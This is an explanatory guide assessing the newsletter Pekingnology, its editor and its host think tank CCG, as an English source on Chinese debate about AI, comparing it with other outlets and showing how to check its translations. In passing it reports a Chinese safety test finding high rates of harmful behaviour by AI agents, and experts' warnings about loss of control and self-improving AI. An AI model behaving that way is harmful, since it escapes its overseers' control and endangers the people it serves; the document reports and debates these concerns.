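# Pekingnology as an English-language source on Chinese debate about AI

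## What Pekingnology is and who stands behind it

Pekingnology is an English-language newsletter about Chinese policy debate. Zichen Wang, who worked for more than eleven years at Xinhua, China's state news agency, founded it in May 2020. He now edits it from Beijing, where he works for the Center for China and Globalization (CCG), a think tank. Many issues are translations of Chinese texts with a short introduction, and others contain Wang's own comments on a dispute in the news. In the second half of 2026, a growing share of issues dealt with artificial intelligence.

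Chinese scholars, officials and company executives argue about AI mostly in Chinese, in party newspapers, journals, and blogs on WeChat, China's main messaging app. English readers therefore depend on whoever selects and translates the texts. They can easily overlook the selection, in which an editor chooses one text over the many others that stay in Chinese. They also depend on others for a text's provenance, which includes where it first appeared, who spoke or wrote it, and who edited or translated it.

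On 2 August 2026 Pekingnology published a piece on investment by Xu Gao, chief economist of Bank of China International. Xu had written it as a chapter for a book explaining the premier's annual policy report, and had posted it on his WeChat blog nine weeks earlier, on 31 May. Pekingnology's introduction gives these details and links to the Chinese original. Xu remarks in passing that AI will raise power demand so much that China must invest heavily in supply, since it still generates less than 60 per cent as much electricity per head as the United States. The title does not mention AI, so someone searching by headline for Chinese views on AI would have missed the piece.

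### From Xinhua to a think tank

Wang earned his bachelor's degree in Shandong province in 2011 and went to work for Xinhua. ChinaFile, an online magazine about China, lists his postings as Harbin, Jinan, Brussels and Beijing. He spent 29 months in Brussels covering the European Union, and began Pekingnology there as a personal project. On the newsletter's About page, he says he started it "from scratch within China's state apparatus without official approval".

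Wang is the only source for the claim that Xinhua did not approve the newsletter, and the claim is convenient for a newsletter whose foreign readers tend to distrust Chinese state media. He ran it for almost two and a half years while on Xinhua's payroll, so Xinhua presumably tolerated it, whether or not it approved.

Wang's stated aims from that period are more mixed than the story of an unauthorised start might suggest. In *Merry Chrismas*, a note to readers from December 2024, he recalled what he and Yang Liu, a co-writer who has since left, told subscribers at Christmas 2020. They hoped to contribute to a more nuanced understanding of China or, "in the more official language", to a "true, multi-dimensional, and panoramic view" of the country. His purpose overlaps with that of the party-state (the Chinese Communist Party and the government it directs), which also wants to change how foreigners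 see China. This is a reason to think about which texts he would want foreigners to read, though it does not make the translations wrong.

In October 2022 Wang left Xinhua for CCG, where he became a research fellow and director for international communications. He took leave from July 2024 to July 2025 for a master's degree in public policy at Princeton, on a full fellowship from the university's policy school, then returned to CCG. He has been its deputy secretary-general since December 2025, so the editor of Pekingnology now helps run the institution that houses it. The secretary-general is Mabel Lu Miao, who founded CCG with its president, Wang Huiyao.

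### Ownership, sister newsletters and readers

In his summary of the agreement with CCG, Wang says that he brought Pekingnology there and will remain its editor, and that CCG "takes no position on issues raised here." He does not say who owns the newsletter or what would happen to it if he left, and the other evidence is mixed. In August 2026 the newsletter's feed listed Zichen Wang personally as the copyright holder, and his Christmas note thanked CCG for "graciously hosting us", which suggests that CCG is a host rather than the owner. But on the About page he calls two further titles "CCG's two other newsletters", which implies that Pekingnology is also CCG's. It is plausible that the newsletter belongs to Wang and that CCG employs the people who make it.

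Of the other two newsletters, The East is Read offers briefings drawn mostly from mainland Chinese sources, and CCG Update reports on the think tank's own work. Wang edits both, as well as Pekingnology. The East is Read lists Yuxuan Jia as its associate editor since July 2023. She joined CCG straight from Beijing Foreign Studies University and also signs many of Pekingnology's translations, which ChatGPT often drafts first. Pekingnology reposts items from both other newsletters, so someone who subscribes only to Pekingnology still sees a good part of what the team produces.

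Pekingnology had about 600 subscribers at Christmas 2020. Four years later, Wang put the number at 17,528. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Zichen Wang*, a biography from his Princeton year, gives "nearly 20,000" subscribers for Pekingnology and 11,000 for The East is Read. These figures are well over a year old, and the two subscriber lists very likely overlap.

Wang also describes Pekingnology as the English-language newsletter based in mainland China with the largest subscriber base and "the greatest influence" among overseas audiences. This is a small field, and the description is his own. Bruegel's *Zichen Wang*, a biography on the Brussels economics think tank's site, says something similar about subscriptions, but contributors usually supply such texts themselves, so it adds little evidence. The claim about subscribers may well be right, but influence is harder to measure.

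### CCG and the dispute over its independence

CCG was founded in 2008 and calls itself a non-governmental think tank. To support that description, Wang cites its consultative status at the United Nations, its rating as a non-governmental organisation by Beijing's civil affairs authorities, and its place among the top 50 "best independent think tanks" in a 2020 University of Pennsylvania index. He writes that the Chinese government has no budget for CCG. It is funded by donations and grants from companies and individuals, and by fees for research, events, training and publishing. Those fees come from "public and private sectors", so CCG may still receive state money from government customers.

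The best-documented criticism concerns the founder. When the American news company Semafor partnered with CCG on a business forum in 2023, Axios' *Semafor's China problem* (2023) reported that CCG began under the auspices of the Western Returned Scholars Association, a body for Chinese who have studied abroad. The party's United Front Work Department directs the association. The department builds support for the party among non-members and works to marginalise dissent, both in China and abroad. Alex Joske, an Australian researcher, wrote in 2018 that Wang Huiyao was an adviser to the department and a member of several united front groups.

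Wang Huiyao's handling of the link has probably hurt CCG's reputation more than the link itself. His Chinese-language biography on CCG's website once mentioned the advisory post, but the English one left it out. After *Foreign Policy* reported the link in 2018, he deleted the line from the Chinese version. The same year, he withdrew from a panel about the department.

CCG rejects the charge. Its spokesperson told Axios that "two individual human beings" founded the think tank and that the association does not lead, oversee, regulate or finance it. Axios then cited an October 2015 statement from CCG's website that named a committee of the association as one of CCG's initiators. The spokesperson replied that staff had described the founding "incorrectly". To make a private think tank viable "in a formidable institutional environment", the spokesperson said, they had mentioned its most plausible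 link to an established organisation.

This explanation has some basis, since private research bodies in China do have trouble registering and surviving without a patron. But it means CCG gave one account of its origins when a tie to an official body was useful at home, and the opposite account when the tie became awkward abroad. Outsiders cannot easily tell which account is accurate.

Wang Huiyao's own conference biographies openly list his other official connections, so these are not in serious dispute. The World Economic Forum's *Wang Huiyao* lists him as a counsellor to the State Council (China's cabinet), vice-chairman of an association under the commerce ministry, chairman of a society under the labour ministry and vice-chairman of the returned scholars' association. Les Rencontres Économiques' *Huiyao Wang*, from a French economics conference, calls him a former counsellor and lists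 current posts in two bodies under the foreign ministry. Such records are common among the leaders of Chinese think tanks. The posts show that his standing depends on good relations with several ministries, but not that anyone in government instructs CCG.

However, the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank that is often critical of Beijing, described CCG in 2024 as private and without official governmental affiliation. Chinese nationalists have also attacked CCG repeatedly, including in 2020, when it supported easier residence rules for foreigners.

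Pekingnology publishes articles that a mouthpiece would avoid. Media Bias Fact Check's *Pekingnology*, an August 2026 entry on an American site that rates news outlets, cites an essay in favour of political pluralism and local autonomy, and an article about the arbitrary detention and forced labour that past policies imposed on rural migrants. The site rated the newsletter "least biased" but noted that Wang's own commentary is sometimes sympathetic to China. Such ratings deserve only modest weight, but anyone can look up the two articles.

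"Non-governmental" seems a fair description of CCG's budget and legal form but a poor guide to how freely it can act. For readers of Pekingnology, the more likely problem is omission, because an editor in Wang's position has reasons to leave some texts untranslated even without instructions from above.

CCG also appears in the newsletter's contents. Pekingnology's *Sitemap* (2026) lists about 163 titles from January to mid-November. Fourteen name CCG's president, Wang Huiyao, mostly above his own opinion pieces, and at least eight more announce or transcribe CCG events. Together these make up roughly one title in seven. The newsletter publishes Wang's opinions more than once a month, though CCG itself may take no position on the newsletter's content.

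### What fills the issues

Economics and foreign policy account for well over half of the 2026 titles. Pekingnology published economists on weak consumption, public investment, pensions and the international use of the renminbi, and international relations scholars on Taiwan, Washington and the Gulf. Much of the rest covers Chinese society and the media, including frozen villages in Hebei, an academic fraud scandal, a hit legal drama and the public relations habits of technology companies. In mid-June, its front page covered subsidies, electric cars, human development and foreign navies in the Western Pacific, but had nothing on AI.

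Judging by their titles, 14 of the 163 items concern AI. The same number name CCG's president, and two titles do both. Only three of the AI items were among the hundred or so published before August, or about 3 per cent. The other eleven were among the 61 published after 2 August, or about 18 per cent. About half of the 14 deal with risk, governance or talks with the United States. The rest cover topics including healthcare, jobs, a ban at ByteDance (the owner of TikTok) on copying rival models, and a study tour of AI and manufacturing.

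Counting titles somewhat understates how much Pekingnology covers AI, as Xu Gao's remark about electricity shows. Of the twelve items it listed between 12 October and 2 November, two were about AI. One covered paid promotion for the Chinese model Kimi, and the other was an argument by Wang Huiyao about US-China talks. Two more touched on AI indirectly. In one, a former commerce minister insisted at a CCG forum that AI would not replace human beings, and in the other, a health economist counted AI-enabled care among the keys to China's pharmaceutical ambitions.

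### The AI talks between Washington and Beijing

Several of the AI items from the autumn are written for readers who have followed the intergovernmental AI dialogue, the official US-China talks on AI that began in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The foreign ministry's department for North America led the Chinese side, and the White House National Security Council and the State Department the American one. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, took the choice of department as a sign that Beijing saw the meeting mainly as part of managing relations with Washington, with AI safety second. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on China's AI industry. The two sides did not issue a joint statement or agree on any project.

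The same writer had also sat in on Track II dialogue, in which scholars, former officials and other experts from the two countries meet unofficially. There the Americans mostly wanted to know whether China took catastrophic risks from advanced models seriously. Most of the Chinese experts cared more about export controls and China's right to develop the technology.

In November 2024, at a summit in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Official talks on AI safety then largely lapsed until Donald Trump visited China in May 2026. On 19 May a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman announced that the two leaders had agreed to launch a government-to-government dialogue on AI. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* recorded that the White House had made no formal announcement by then. Treasury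 Secretary Scott Bessent spoke on television about a protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Trump was less enthusiastic, saying that it was hard for competitors to agree on guardrails.

After the presidents met again in September 2026, the United States announced a bilateral AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported that month in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Wang Huiyao responded to this stage of the talks in a Pekingnology article on 20 October, arguing that a hotline and an ad hoc dialogue were not enough.

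In November Trump and Xi discussed AI again, in Shenzhen. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while the Chinese account mentioned keeping AI "always under human control". Bessent added that the leaders had agreed humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (November 2026) noted that no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement.

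## Choosing between Pekingnology, Sinocism, ChinaTalk and DigiChina

Pekingnology has three well-known English-language alternatives, all American. Bill Bishop, an entrepreneur and former media executive, writes Sinocism, a newsletter on Chinese politics and policy. Jordan Schneider, who used to work for the research firm Rhodium Group and the hedge fund Bridgewater, founded ChinaTalk, a podcast and newsletter on China and technology. DigiChina is a Stanford University project that translates and explains Chinese technology policy. Most of the basic facts in the table come from the outlets' own pages.

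| | Pekingnology | Sinocism | ChinaTalk | DigiChina |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run by | Zichen Wang | Bill Bishop | Jordan Schneider, with four staff | Graham Webster |
| Based in | Beijing | Washington | United States | Stanford, California |
| Money | CCG, from donations, grants and fees | Subscriptions only ($20 a month or $218 a year) | Subscriptions, advertising, sponsors, grants | Mainly the Ford Foundation |
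| Typical issue | Full translation, or an essay by Wang | Digest of the news with commentary and links | Interview transcript or analysis | Translated document, or a forum of experts |
| Pace | Several items a week | Four issues a week | Roughly weekly podcast, plus articles | Irregular |
| Share on AI | About 9 per cent of 2026 titles, 18 per cent since August | One subject among many | A main subject, with chips and war | 4 of 10 newsletter items, January 2023 to May 2025 |
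| Active in 2026 | Until mid-November at least | Until late August at least | Until mid-November at least | Until July at least |

### What each position allows

Bishop lived in China for more than a decade and moved from Beijing to Washington in 2015. Substack, which hosts his newsletter, says Sinocism began as a blog about stories on the Chinese internet that English-language media had missed. The Chinese government blocked it after a few months, so he sent it out by email. He has no Chinese employer to protect, and he notes in *Get smarter about China* that subscriptions are his only revenue. This leaves him freer than the other three editors to be blunt about the party. He claims nearly 400,000 readers, and in 2021 even a Xinhua magazine called Sinocism required reading for Western elites who follow China. But as a digest, it gives most Chinese texts only a few lines, and much of the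 commentary is for paying subscribers.

Sinocism publishes some full translations and makes them much as Pekingnology does. Its version of an article by Li (2026), *Strengthening Translation Capacity in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, is labelled "Translated by ChatGPT, edited by Sinocism.com". Readers therefore can't avoid machine-drafted English by choosing Sinocism over Pekingnology.

Schneider's ChinaTalk is a better source on Washington than on Beijing. It calls itself a "hybrid think tank and media outlet" and counts White House officials and congressional staff among its readers, and its guests are often former American officials. On 16 November, Schneider discussed a new export control rule and the case for much heavier penalties with two people who had served on Biden's National Security Council. The outlet passed 75,000 Substack subscribers in mid-2026, according to *The 20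 Most Interesting Ideas We've Found in 2026*.

ChinaTalk's past funders include Anthropic, the American AI company, and Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work. Anthropic campaigns for tighter controls on chip sales to China, a subject ChinaTalk covers often. ChinaTalk discloses the grants but not their size or date. Readers should know about this funding when an episode covers chips, though it does not prove that the coverage is slanted.

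DigiChina began in 2017 at New America, a Washington think tank. Webster, its editor-in-chief, had earlier run Track II dialogues with China for Yale Law School, and he took the project to Stanford in 2019, according to CISAC's *Graham Webster*, his biography at a Stanford security centre. DigiChina is still at Stanford, in the Freeman Spogli Institute for International Studies. Many older articles link to the New America site, but New America (2021) said DigiChina would make any updates only to the Stanford versions.

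DigiChina mainly does two things. It translates official documents in full, such as the New Generation AI Development Plan, the Chinese government's 2017 strategy for the industry, so readers can check a target or a deadline without relying on a summary. It also puts a single question to a group of specialists. On 25 April 2025 Xi Jinping presided over a study session on AI for the Politburo, the party's top leadership body. He called for innovation, self-reliance and a leading role in global standards, according to a summary by CSIS, a Washington think tank that also translates Chinese texts. Ten days later DigiChina sent its subscribers the views of eight specialists, including Paul Triolo and Helen Toner, on what was new, old and missing in Xi's message. The obvious comparison was the Politburo's previous AI session, in 2018.

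A forum of this kind is good at showing where a text departs from earlier ones, which a single translation cannot do. But DigiChina publishes too rarely for anyone to follow events through it. It sent out only two newsletters in 2024. Its forum on Xi's speech at the World AI Conference, *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, dates from July 2026, so the project is still active.

Pekingnology's advantage is that its editor, Wang, lives among the people he translates, and it sometimes prints things an outsider would be unlikely to find. On 20 May 2026 it reported on a purported reply from China's Supreme People's Court to a petition. The reply suggested that discrimination against gay and transgender people is unlawful, and the newsletter described the document as seemingly credible but unverified. Wang's position in Beijing therefore does not keep him from sensitive subjects, though it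 probably limits what he can write about the leadership or Taiwan.

### Two specialist sources

A reader interested only in AI may do better to start with one of two narrower newsletters. ChinAI, by Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, is free to read and consists mostly of translations. In round-ups such as *Around the Horn (26th episode)*, Ding previews ten recent Chinese articles, describes their outlets, and lets readers vote on which he should translate next. This makes the selection unusually open, though readers may not choose the most important text. One of the ten articles covered a safety test of AI agents by a think tank under China's industry ministry, which found high rates of harmful behaviour in several areas. The two readers who voted in the comments instead chose articles on companion robots and the ambitions of American AI companies. The other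 newsletter, "AI Safety in China", is by Concordia AI, a Beijing-based social enterprise, and follows what Chinese officials, scholars and laboratories say and do about the risks of advanced AI.

### One summit, several accounts

Donald Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 produced a new phrase for the US-China relationship and an agreement to hold official talks on AI. It also prompted a rush of Chinese commentary. *Watching the Watchers*, an essay on China's America specialists, counts some forty pieces by Chinese scholars within a week, only a fraction of which any one outlet could translate.

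Xi told Trump on 14 May that they had agreed to build "a constructive China-US relationship of strategic stability". The same day, Sinocism's *Trump meets Xi* printed the passage in English and Chinese. Bishop noted that the White House's much shorter account did not mention the phrase. He warned that Beijing could later treat new American technology controls as violations of what the leaders had agreed.

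The White House adopted the phrase three days later but added "on the basis of fairness and reciprocity". Bishop (2026), in *US-China summit outcomes*, still called this "a big win for Xi Jinping", because earlier American governments had refused such wording. He believed Trump's team understood that Beijing would use the calm to reduce its reliance on the United States.

*Beijing Wrote the Script*, a commentary from the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, was harsher. It explained that the party governs partly through fixed phrases, called *tifa*, which officials repeat word for word to show loyalty. It argued that Washington, by repeating one, had given Beijing a tool for condemning future arms sales to Taiwan. The White House had most likely taken the phrase for diplomatic boilerplate.

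Wang replied on 21 May in Pekingnology's *Beijing Did Not Simply "Write the Script"*. He reconstructs the phrase piece by piece:

- "Strategic stability" was already American usage, since Secretary of State Marco Rubio had applied it to relations with China months earlier. On its own it reminds Chinese listeners of the Cold War nuclear balance, a comparison Beijing dislikes.
- "Constructive" and "relationship" were Beijing's contribution. The first moves the phrase closer to cooperation, and the second turns a description of the mood into a formula meant to guide both governments.
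- "On the basis of fairness and reciprocity" was Washington's condition. It did not appear in the public Chinese accounts.

Wang concludes that both sides bargained knowingly, so critics should ask whether the bargain was worth it.

The point about Rubio holds up. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, the sociologist Junmin Wang also dates the American use of "strategic stability" to February 2026. Wang is less fair when he accuses the German Marshall Fund of a factual mistake for saying that "the same wording" appeared in both statements, because its commentary quotes the White House sentence in full, including the American condition. The commentary's real weakness is that it then gives the condition no weight.

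Wang's essay leaves out the commentary's main warning, that China might misuse the phrase over Taiwan, and does not mention Taiwan at all. He may have wanted only to write about how the two sides arrived at the phrase, but an editor in Beijing could hardly have discussed that warning in public. A reader who saw only his reply would not know that the commentary had raised it.

Xi had said that the new relationship was "not a slogan". Wang writes in the essay that, as he understands it, the American side insisted on this, a claim that none of the American accounts made. He names no source, and his explanation of the motive is a guess. Such remarks make an editor with contacts in Beijing worth reading, but this one needs confirmation before being cited as fact.

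Pekingnology ran three more pieces on the summit or its aftermath over the next two weeks. One was by CCG's president, and another was the transcript of a CCG event. The third, on 5 June, was a translation of Jia Min, a research fellow at the Shanghai Development Research Foundation. She argues that Beijing now speaks more openly of competing with the United States, but describes the competition as limited and manageable. Bishop had made a similar observation in a couple of sentences on the first day of the summit, and added that Beijing might get to define what counts as acceptable competition. Pekingnology's readers got the argument three weeks later, but from a Chinese scholar.

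None of these pieces was mainly about the AI dialogue, judging by their titles and summaries, and Wang's essay does not mention it. In May, a reader who wanted to understand the talks needed another source.

In Sinocism's first report, Bishop quoted Bessent on the planned AI protocol and remarked that much did not yet sound settled. He also quoted at length from a paper released that day, in which Anthropic argued that tighter chip controls would help democracies set the rules for AI. Ding spent a whole issue of ChinAI, *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, attacking the same paper. He argues that new technologies take decades to spread through economies and armies, and that tighter controls would undermine cooperation on safety. A reader objected in the comments that Ding hardly considers AI speeding up its own development. The objection is fair, since electricity, one of his main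 precedents, could not improve itself.

The most useful part of ChinaTalk's coverage came from guests who had recently been in China. In *Prestige on the Cheap*, the historian Sergey Radchenko recalled asking Chinese experts in Beijing about nuclear arms control. They told him they could not discuss it but could talk about regulating AI. Kevin Xu, who writes the newsletter Interconnected, had just spent nine days there and said that every Chinese laboratory he met complained of too little computing power. He thought that this shortage and Mythos, an Anthropic model whose hacking ability had alarmed banks and governments, gave Washington a strong position. Readers have no Chinese text against which to check these first-hand impressions. Live conversation also produces errors. The transcript places the 2025 trade truce in Bali, but Trump and Xi met in Busan. An earlier episode, Schneider and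 Chow (2026), *Macartney to Mar-a-Lago*, covered China's approach to AI risk in more depth, but behind the paywall.

DigiChina gathered six specialists, two of whom discussed the AI talks at some length. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society explained why Beijing might want them. In her account, Chinese officials at first treated Mythos as American hype or as a pretext for restricting Chinese access. They then began to worry that American companies would keep such tools to themselves while Chinese telecoms and logistics networks stayed exposed. Triolo proposed going further and bringing China into joint defensive work. Lee gives the best short explanation of Beijing's motive in any of these sources, though she is inferring it as an outside analyst and quotes no Chinese official.

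Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026) came closest to what a student of Chinese thinking on AI would want. It separates what the two governments had confirmed from what they had not, including Bessent's forecast that talks could start within four to eight weeks. It then summarises Chinese experts by name and date:

- Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University called a sweeping framework unrealistic and preferred narrow steps, such as exchanges on safety testing and a channel for reporting AI incidents.
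- Sun Chenghao, also of Tsinghua, wanted to extend the 2024 understanding on human control of nuclear weapons to other nuclear powers.
- Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supported sharing test methods and incident reports, but said China would not accept being "folded passively" into rules that Washington had written alone.

The same digest covers a report from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, apparently the one that Bishop translated in full. Concordia AI calls the institute one of China's oldest and most respected foreign policy think tanks, while Bishop calls it the think tank of the Ministry of State Security, China's main intelligence agency. Both descriptions are accurate, but Bishop's is more useful for judging whose view the report may reflect. Concordia AI picked out the passage on AI, in which the institute warns that loss of control could cause nuclear,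 biological and financial crises.

### Which source for which question

DigiChina is the first place to look for the text of a rule, provided the reader checks which version it has translated. Its April 2023 translation of China's generative AI rules, for example, is of the draft that regulators circulated for comment. CSIS is a useful second source for leaders' speeches and scholarly articles.

Sinocism is the best choice for the day's news, and probably worth the price for anyone who needs it every week. ChinaTalk is stronger on chips and on what Washington is likely to do next, so it only occasionally helps with questions about Chinese opinion.

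Pekingnology and The East is Read are best for following a scholar's argument, because they usually print all of it. But readers can mistake one translated scholar's view for that of the whole profession. Sinification, a monthly digest of Chinese academic debate on Sinocism's site, partly corrects for this by showing where scholars disagree. For instance, Sinification's *Strategic Stability, Structural Strain* (2026) reports that the economist Li Xunlei thinks more stimulus would deepen China's imbalances, while Liu Shijin would rather spend infrastructure money on rural pensions. In October The East is Read published a full piece by Li on China's ageing population, which lets readers follow his reasoning.

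None of the four regularly covers technical safety work. "AI Safety in China" is the better starting point for laboratories' safety tests, benchmarks and expert proposals on loss of control, and ChinAI is useful for related Chinese industry and media reports.

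## How to read and check one of its AI translations

A reader who knows no Chinese can check nearly everything about a translation except its line-by-line accuracy. Six checks cover most of this, and the first few take only minutes.

1. Find the original and its publisher. Pekingnology usually prints the Chinese title above its English one, and anyone can paste that title into a search engine.
2. Identify the speaker's official roles. A professor may also chair a national committee, and a retired official may have held a vice-minister's rank.
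3. Separate the editor's introduction from the text. The introduction often ties the piece to that week's news, which the Chinese author may not have had in mind.
4. Learn who reviewed the translation. Some authors revise the English themselves and some only give permission. For other pieces the newsletter mentions neither.
5. Compare another version, such as a recording, a text from the speaker's own institution or a second translation.
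6. Ask what the selection leaves out, both from the event and from the speaker's other work.

### How the English comes about

Wang says that AI often produces the first draft of a translation, which then goes through "rigorous human review, correction, and editing". For his own commentary, he almost always works out the points and the logic himself, then has ChatGPT turn them into a readable draft, because English is not his native language. He accepts that some readers may find the result "AI-generated", but says he checks and edits every piece.

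This is a reasonable way to work, but we have only Wang's word for how rigorous the review is. Good language models now seldom produce obvious nonsense. They are more likely to drop a hedge, change a "should" to a "must" or misspell a foreign name when converting it back from Chinese, and the English still reads well. Before quoting a sentence, a reader can translate the Chinese with a different model and compare the two versions. If they differ on a negative, a number or the strength of a claim, the reader should ask someone who knows Chinese. Even if the versions match, both models may have made the same mistake.

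### Xue Lan in the *People's Daily*

At the end of July 2026, the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's official newspaper, published an interview with Xue Lan, a scholar of technology policy at Tsinghua University. Yang Qiaochu interviewed him during the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai.

Pekingnology (2026) introduces Xue in the interview as dean of Schwarzman College and of Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG). It leaves out that he also chairs China's national expert committee on AI governance, which it mentions when introducing one of his speeches. Someone who read only the interview would take him for an academic without an official role.

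The introduction also recommends the interview as background to the AI safety talks that Beijing and Washington reportedly planned for mid-September, but Xue and Yang never mention them. Xue's only remarks on American policy are that he will not comment further and that there is "little reason to expect more from it" at present.

Xue sorts the risks of AI into three kinds:

- People may misuse it, maliciously or otherwise.
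- Humans may lose control of it, which he calls the most concerning risk.
- It may disrupt different parts of society, which he calls systemic risk.

He says the first two have already begun to emerge, while the third is only starting to appear because society has not yet adopted AI on a truly large scale. He gives no example of loss of control, though he counts it among the risks already emerging.

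Towards the end, Xue notes that people often describe humans and AI as partners, with neither the master of the other. Yang replies that a partnership would make AI an agent in its own right. Xue grants that this will be contentious and says that in his own view "humanity must retain ultimate control". He then describes a stage that "must be avoided", in which AI improves itself in a cycle without further involvement from human engineers, so that nobody could know how capable it might become.

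Yang, not Xue, says that people "would be taken out of the loop." Xue reports that a growing number of people in the industry are asking whether to pause, but he does not say that he is one of them. When Yang asks whether a pause could work, Xue moves on to self-improving AI without answering. A headline saying that a Chinese government adviser had called for a pause would therefore be wrong.

Much of the politics also comes from Yang's questions. In one answer Xue says China has a strong sense of responsibility as a major country. Yang begins the next question with "As you have just said" and turns this into the Communist Party's "deep concern for the world and humanity", although Xue did not mention the party in that answer. Xue does not object and goes on to praise the party's ability to learn. Earlier he had called Xi Jinping's vision and foresight on AI "truly remarkable".

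A party newspaper more or less expects such praise and probably discourages criticism, so the praise reveals little about Xue's private opinions. In April he told an American audience that China's system for regulating AI "still has weaknesses and problems here and there", whereas in the *People's Daily* he says that no other country is as proactive.

The same setting makes his warnings more interesting, since the party's own editors printed them. He made similar points in a television conversation in August, which Yicai's *AI狂飙，如何踩住“刹车”？* ("As AI Races Ahead, How Do We Hit the Brakes?", 2026) summarises. He suggested technical red lines for AI, like the international rules against the spread of nuclear weapons. According to the summary, he also signed a 2024 appeal in the journal *Science* for a safety brake on AI.

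*Leading Global AI Governance by Expanding the Supply of International Public Goods* (Xue and Chen, 2026) appeared on the theory page of the *People's Daily* on 20 August. Xue is an insider, and the official language in the article was not simply added by the newspaper. His co-author, Chen Ying, works at a research centre for Xi Jinping Thought.

### Xue Lan's speech at Tsinghua

Pekingnology does not say whether Xue saw its translation of the interview, but he did "review and revise" its translation of a speech he gave at a Tsinghua conference on the digital economy. A Tsinghua institute had posted the Chinese text of the speech on its WeChat blog on 30 July. This gives the speech translation better provenance than the interview translation, but where its English differs from the Chinese, Xue may have changed his wording on purpose.

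Xue (2026), in *Xue Lan on AI Governance*, argues against technological determinism, the view that technology develops along its own path and society has to adapt. People who apply this view to AI expect better models and more computing power to bring economic and social progress by themselves. Xue says that outside a few sectors AI has so far produced much anticipation but few tangible results. AI was reported years ago to read medical images more accurately than doctors, but hospitals still have to settle who takes responsibility when a life is at stake. Californian regulators told him that self-driving lorries were technically ready for long motorway routes, but they did not expect quick adoption because the drivers' unions strongly opposed it.

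He prefers a theory of coevolution, in which technology and society shape each other, and illustrates it with the history of the car:

- For a decade or two after Karl Benz built his prototype, cars were status symbols for a few rich people, and most traffic still moved by horse.
- Between about 1910 and 1945 cars entered ordinary life. Ford cut the price of the Model T from $850 to $300, and governments built suitable roads. Longer journeys created a demand for petrol stations, and buyers needed loans and insurance. Accidents led to driving licences, traffic lights and traffic law.
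- After the Second World War mass ownership changed society itself. American families moved to suburbs, shops followed them, and the need for oil reshaped international politics.

Xue compares today's large language models to the engines of early cars. He thinks AI still lacks much of its equivalent of roads, traffic rules and driving habits. He wants three kinds of infrastructure. The physical kind includes chips, data centres, networks and electricity. The institutional kind covers who owns data, who is liable when a system fails, and how to audit and certify AI. The third kind is organisational and cultural, because a company gains little by adding AI to its old routines, and people need skills and trust. He counts the Chinese public's optimism about AI as an advantage.

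Xue missed at least one factual error in his review. The speech gives 1913 as the year Ford introduced the Model T, but Ford launched it in 1908 and brought in the moving assembly line in 1913. An author's review is good evidence that the English expresses what he means, but readers still need to check the facts.

The comparison explains well why adoption can lag behind capability. It is of little use for understanding loss of control, which the speech addresses only when Xue says that humans should keep ultimate authority in workplaces they share with AI. It is also hard to reconcile with the interview, where he says that a new technology can now arrive "like a tsunami", leaving society no time to absorb it. Someone who read only the speech might conclude that slow adoption is his main worry about AI.

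### The Sanders panel

In spring 2026 the American senator Bernie Sanders held a public discussion on Capitol Hill about the existential risks of AI. His guests were the physicist Max Tegmark, the AI researcher David Krueger and, by video from China, Xue and Zeng Yi. Zeng is dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and sits on the national committee that Xue chairs. Everyone spoke English, so Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation* is a transcript, which readers can check against the recording.

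The newsletter dates the event to "Last Friday (April 30)", but 30 April was a Thursday. Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026), a report from Washington, puts it on the evening of Wednesday 29 April. It was already 7 a.m. on Thursday 30 April for the Chinese guests, which probably explains the newsletter's date. The newsletter's later introduction to Xue's speech puts the panel in May. These errors do little harm, but they show that the newsletter's human review can miss mistakes that are easy to find with a calendar.

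Sanders first asked whether scientists who warn of human extinction are exaggerating. Zeng sided with the scientists. He said there was no scientific evidence that people can keep superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, safe enough to avoid catastrophe, and no practical method for doing so. He said people may lose control by handing decisions to AI, or because they can no longer tell whether, when and how to intervene, partly because AI works too fast.

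Zeng also argued that nobody can build a perfectly safe AI, citing Gödel's and Turing's results on the limits of proof and computation. This overstates the results, which rule out a general method that settles every case. Someone may still be able to prove that a particular system has a particular safety property.

Krueger thought superintelligence would most likely treat humans as humans have treated the species they wiped out. Zeng disagreed, and thinks it could become "super altruistic", provided people learn to treat other animals better, because AI learns from human behaviour. His institute had sorted threats from AI into 94 classes and found a counterpart in human society for each.

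Broadband Breakfast reports that all four guests thought the extinction warnings were not overstated, but in the transcript Sanders never asks Xue that question. Xue may well agree, since Zeng said they had both backed a statement against building superintelligence, but Xue did not say so at the panel.

Xue spoke mainly about cooperation. He called international efforts fragmented, and blamed slow governance, geopolitical rivalry and uncertainty about the risks. He rejected the "inaccurate narrative" of an AI race between the United States and China, and proposed "safe zones" in which the two could work together on safety standards and protocols. He also wanted them to help poorer countries get access to AI. Zeng asked for practical steps instead of more statements of consensus, and said there was no reason to let AI make decisions about nuclear weapons.

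In the Tsinghua speech, published three months later, Xue explains how to gain "a genuine advantage in this long-term competition". He means competition between whole economic and social systems, so he does not flatly contradict himself. But quoting him only against the idea of a race leaves out that he also talks about winning.

Pekingnology's introduction quotes three American critics of the event. Fox News reported that Sanders faced criticism for being too friendly with "Chinese AI governance officials". A *Washington Post* editorial called his hopes of working with China on AI a dangerous "fantasy". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation "set the global standard".

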